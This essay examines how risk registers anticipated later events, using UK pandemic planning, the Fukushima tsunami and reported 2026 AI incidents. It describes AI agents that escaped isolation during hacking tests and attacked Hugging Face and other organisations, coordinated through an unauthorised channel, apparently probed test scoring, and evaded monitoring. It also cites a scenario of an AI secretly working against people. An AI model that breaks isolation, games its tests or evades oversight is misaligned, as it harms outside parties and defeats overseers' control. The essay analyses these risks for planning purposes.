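When Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned the strategy and improvised. Nobody had worked out beforehand when a lockdown would be justified or what it would cost. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. The inquiry estimates that the government spent over £376 billion because of Covid-19. The official risk assessments had not included harm caused by the government's own response. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had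 planned for a population that stayed at home for months.

A planner can therefore name the right end state, judge its severity sensibly and rank it first for 15 years without preparing to prevent it.

An entry on a list can also give false reassurance. Between 2008 and 2019, the UK's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans that health agencies had written for their own use, and it isn't satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

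BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore used their experience of SARS and MERS to plan for rapid increases in testing, contact tracing and quarantine. South Korea had a stronger reason to prepare because it had suffered a major MERS outbreak in its hospitals in 2015. The UK had the same two diseases to learn from and already used contact tracing for small outbreaks of dangerous infections, but it had not prepared to do this on a national scale.

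### Preparing for a disease nobody has seen

Scientists think mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about 750,000 of which could infect people and cause epidemics. Nobody could write a plan for each one. Health planners use the name "Disease X" for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, and Hallett points out that Covid-19 was a Disease X when it emerged.

Disease X is a residual category, but planners can break it down by features that affect the response. The inquiry recommends considering a range of pathogen characteristics, including fatality ratios from 0.01% to 10% and beyond. Suppose planners consider four fatality ratios (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%), three routes of infection (through the air, by contact, and through blood or sex), and whether or not people without symptoms spread the disease. This gives 24 combinations. For each one, a planner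 could ask whether contact tracing would work, how many hospital beds patients would need and whether closing schools would help.

This grid would have included a virus much like Covid-19 without anyone predicting a coronavirus. It would still miss a disease whose important feature wasn't one of the three, such as one that caused few deaths but left many people disabled. Several of the inquiry's witnesses also favoured building flexible capabilities, such as testing, over writing detailed plans for particular diseases. The UK's 2022 risk assessment has more general pandemic scenarios.

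### Fukushima and the height of the wave

Nuclear regulators use lists of *design-basis accidents*, which a plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public. Each has a limit, such as the strongest earthquake or highest wave that engineers have to allow for. These limits make it possible to build a plant, since no wall can stop every conceivable wave. But engineers can easily come to treat anything beyond the limit as something that won't happen.

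On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan's coast cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site. The flooding disabled nearly all the backup power, and without cooling, the cores of three reactors melted.

The plant's original licence was based on a wave of 3.1 metres. Its operator, TEPCO, raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around the damaged reactors was 10 metres above sea level. But in 2008 TEPCO engineers had calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres was possible if a large earthquake struck closer to the plant.

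Analysts had studied this end state, damage to reactor cores, for decades, and they knew that the main pathway to it was a long loss of electrical power. But under Japan's safety guidelines, designers didn't need to consider one, on the assumption that engineers would soon repair the power lines or the generators. The planners therefore ruled this pathway out, and they also greatly underestimated the severity of the wave.

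In its 2012 report, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and said that TEPCO and the regulators should have foreseen and prevented it. The commission found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

Japan's courts have disagreed about how much difference this knowledge could have made. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable for damages. It reasoned that the real tsunami was much larger than the one in the 2008 calculation and came from more directions, so a sea wall designed from that calculation would probably not have prevented the accident. Waterproof rooms for the generators and their switchgear were another option, and they might have worked even if the estimated height was wrong.

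The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but its builders had chosen ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. The plant shut down safely. Planners at both plants had listed tsunamis as a hazard, but those at Onagawa had left a larger margin.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

AI developers could also compare a list with events in 2026. OpenAI's technical report (August 2026) describes how a large group of its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated.

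METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

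In April 2025, OpenAI had warned of a similar danger from strong cyber capabilities, which could let models bypass technical safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment). A model that could also act independently for a long time might compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

OpenAI classed long-range autonomy sufficient for something like a cyberattack as only a Research Category, partly because it thought the threat models were not yet mature enough for closer tracking. The agents showed something close to this level of autonomy in July.

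Here is how the main features of the Hugging Face attack compare with the 2025 document:

| Feature of the attack | Treatment in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Strong hacking ability | Tracked, with thresholds and required safeguards |
| Escape from isolation or monitoring | Named as a risk within the cyber category |
| Long series of actions without direction | Research Category |
| Coordination among hundreds of agents | No category of its own |
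| Escape during a test of hacking ability | Not described as a separate pathway |

The last row raises a problem for anyone who relies on a list of dangerous capabilities. A developer that tracks hacking ability has to test it, and a realistic test gives a model tools and a reason to attack something. If the isolation fails, the test could cause the harm the developer is trying to prevent. This is a reason to make the tests safer rather than abandon them, because a company that never tested its models wouldn't know which ones needed strict isolation.

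In the two older cases, planners had foreseen the end state. It is too early to say the same of these incidents, because nothing lasting followed from them. They fit best under Deviation, the mildest of Stix and colleagues' degrees of loss of control. They do show that a pathway towards something worse is real.

### Did naming the danger change anything?

The tier OpenAI assigned to a capability affected what its staff had to do. Once a model reached the High level in cybersecurity, the framework required strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale internal use. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, five months before the attack.

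Long-range autonomy had no threshold of its own. If a model was already High or Critical in a tracked area, staff had to write a report on the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI put off deciding how long-range autonomy should affect its other rules until the category had "matured".

In such a report, the company's staff could argue that a model lacked the ability to act alone, that it reliably followed instructions, that people and other AI systems would detect harmful actions, or that the model had no access to anything it could damage. The last of these safeguards failed in July, when agents that should have been isolated reached another company. Monitoring didn't stop the attack in time either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after it had ended, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

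Listing the danger had led to rules and tests, but not to safeguards that worked when they were needed. Some of the most specific changes came afterwards. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute limits for raising and investigating alerts in August, and Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The list may still have been useful. We don't know how many escapes the existing safeguards had already prevented, because prevented escapes are rarely reported. We also can't tell whether moving long-range autonomy to the top tier would have helped. Hacking ability was already in the top tier, and agents taking a test of that ability still got out, so the isolation might have failed in the same way.

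### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Unlike the lists of categories discussed so far, it is a detailed story with dates. In it, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its research, China steals one of its models, and by late 2027 the company has a system that is far better than people at AI research and secretly works against them.

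The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can trust, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. At 65% of the scenario's speed, an event it places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months.

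Checking a dated prediction is a much harder test than checking whether an incident fits a broad category, because the prediction can clearly fail. The result suggests that the team understood the direction of AI development quite well but expected it to move faster than it did. But the team graded its own work and had some freedom in deciding which predictions to count and what "on pace" meant.

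The grading provides very little evidence about the end state because both endings follow from the same events in 2025. Suppose a reader gave the extinction ending a probability of 30% and the other ending 70%, ignoring all other possibilities. If the events of 2025 were equally likely on the way to either ending, even a perfect score for 2025 should leave those probabilities unchanged.

If slower progress gives people more time to make AI safe, a result of 65% could be a small reason for optimism. But that depends on how much extra time improves safety, which the grading doesn't measure.

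A planner could still use the part of the scenario that has been graded. If AI agents are taking over research much as the scenario describes, but more slowly, an organisation has reason to prepare for the next steps and expect them later. It can do this without deciding which ending is more likely.

### Why old lists look better afterwards

A list can match later events because its entries are broad. Suppose half of all conceivable AI incidents would count as cyberattacks and another 30% as some other loss of control. A list with just these two entries would match both of two randomly chosen incidents 64% of the time, even if its writers knew nothing about AI. An entry such as "agents escape from a test and attack an outside company" might cover only 2% of conceivable incidents. It would have about a 4% chance of matching at least one of the two by luck, so a match would be far more impressive.

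OpenAI's warning about sandboxing falls between these examples. It describes a kind of failure, but not the setting, the number of agents or the target. It is also one of many warnings in the 2025 framework, and readers who know what happened in July 2026 will notice it more than the warnings about events that haven't happened.

People who helped write an old list could later remember a passing remark as a firm prediction. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar error in a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. Before the visits, they asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, and afterwards they asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

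Investigators have the same difficulty when they judge what officials should have foreseen. Several witnesses told the UK inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", meaning an event no one could reasonably have anticipated. The inquiry rejected this, and I think it was right, because the evidence about SARS, MERS and the 2013 advice predates the pandemic. Investigators have a weaker case when they rely on officials' later statements that a strategy was obviously flawed.

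The choice of cases also makes lists look worse than they are. The UK's pandemic plans and the Fukushima plant are famous because they failed. Safe shutdowns like Onagawa's receive much less attention, so nobody can estimate how often lists fail from well-known disasters. The AI incidents were too small to test a list of catastrophes, and several escapes from tests within a few months are better evidence of how developers ran tests in 2026 than of how a permanent loss of control would begin.

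Planners could make future comparisons fairer by recording, for each entry, what would count as a match, by what date, and what would count as a surprise. A reviewer who hadn't helped write the list could then score it. The record should also state what the organisation did because of each entry, and the reviewer should ask to see the evidence. Anyone who had asked to see the UK's national SARS plan in 2015 would probably have found the problem five years before the pandemic.
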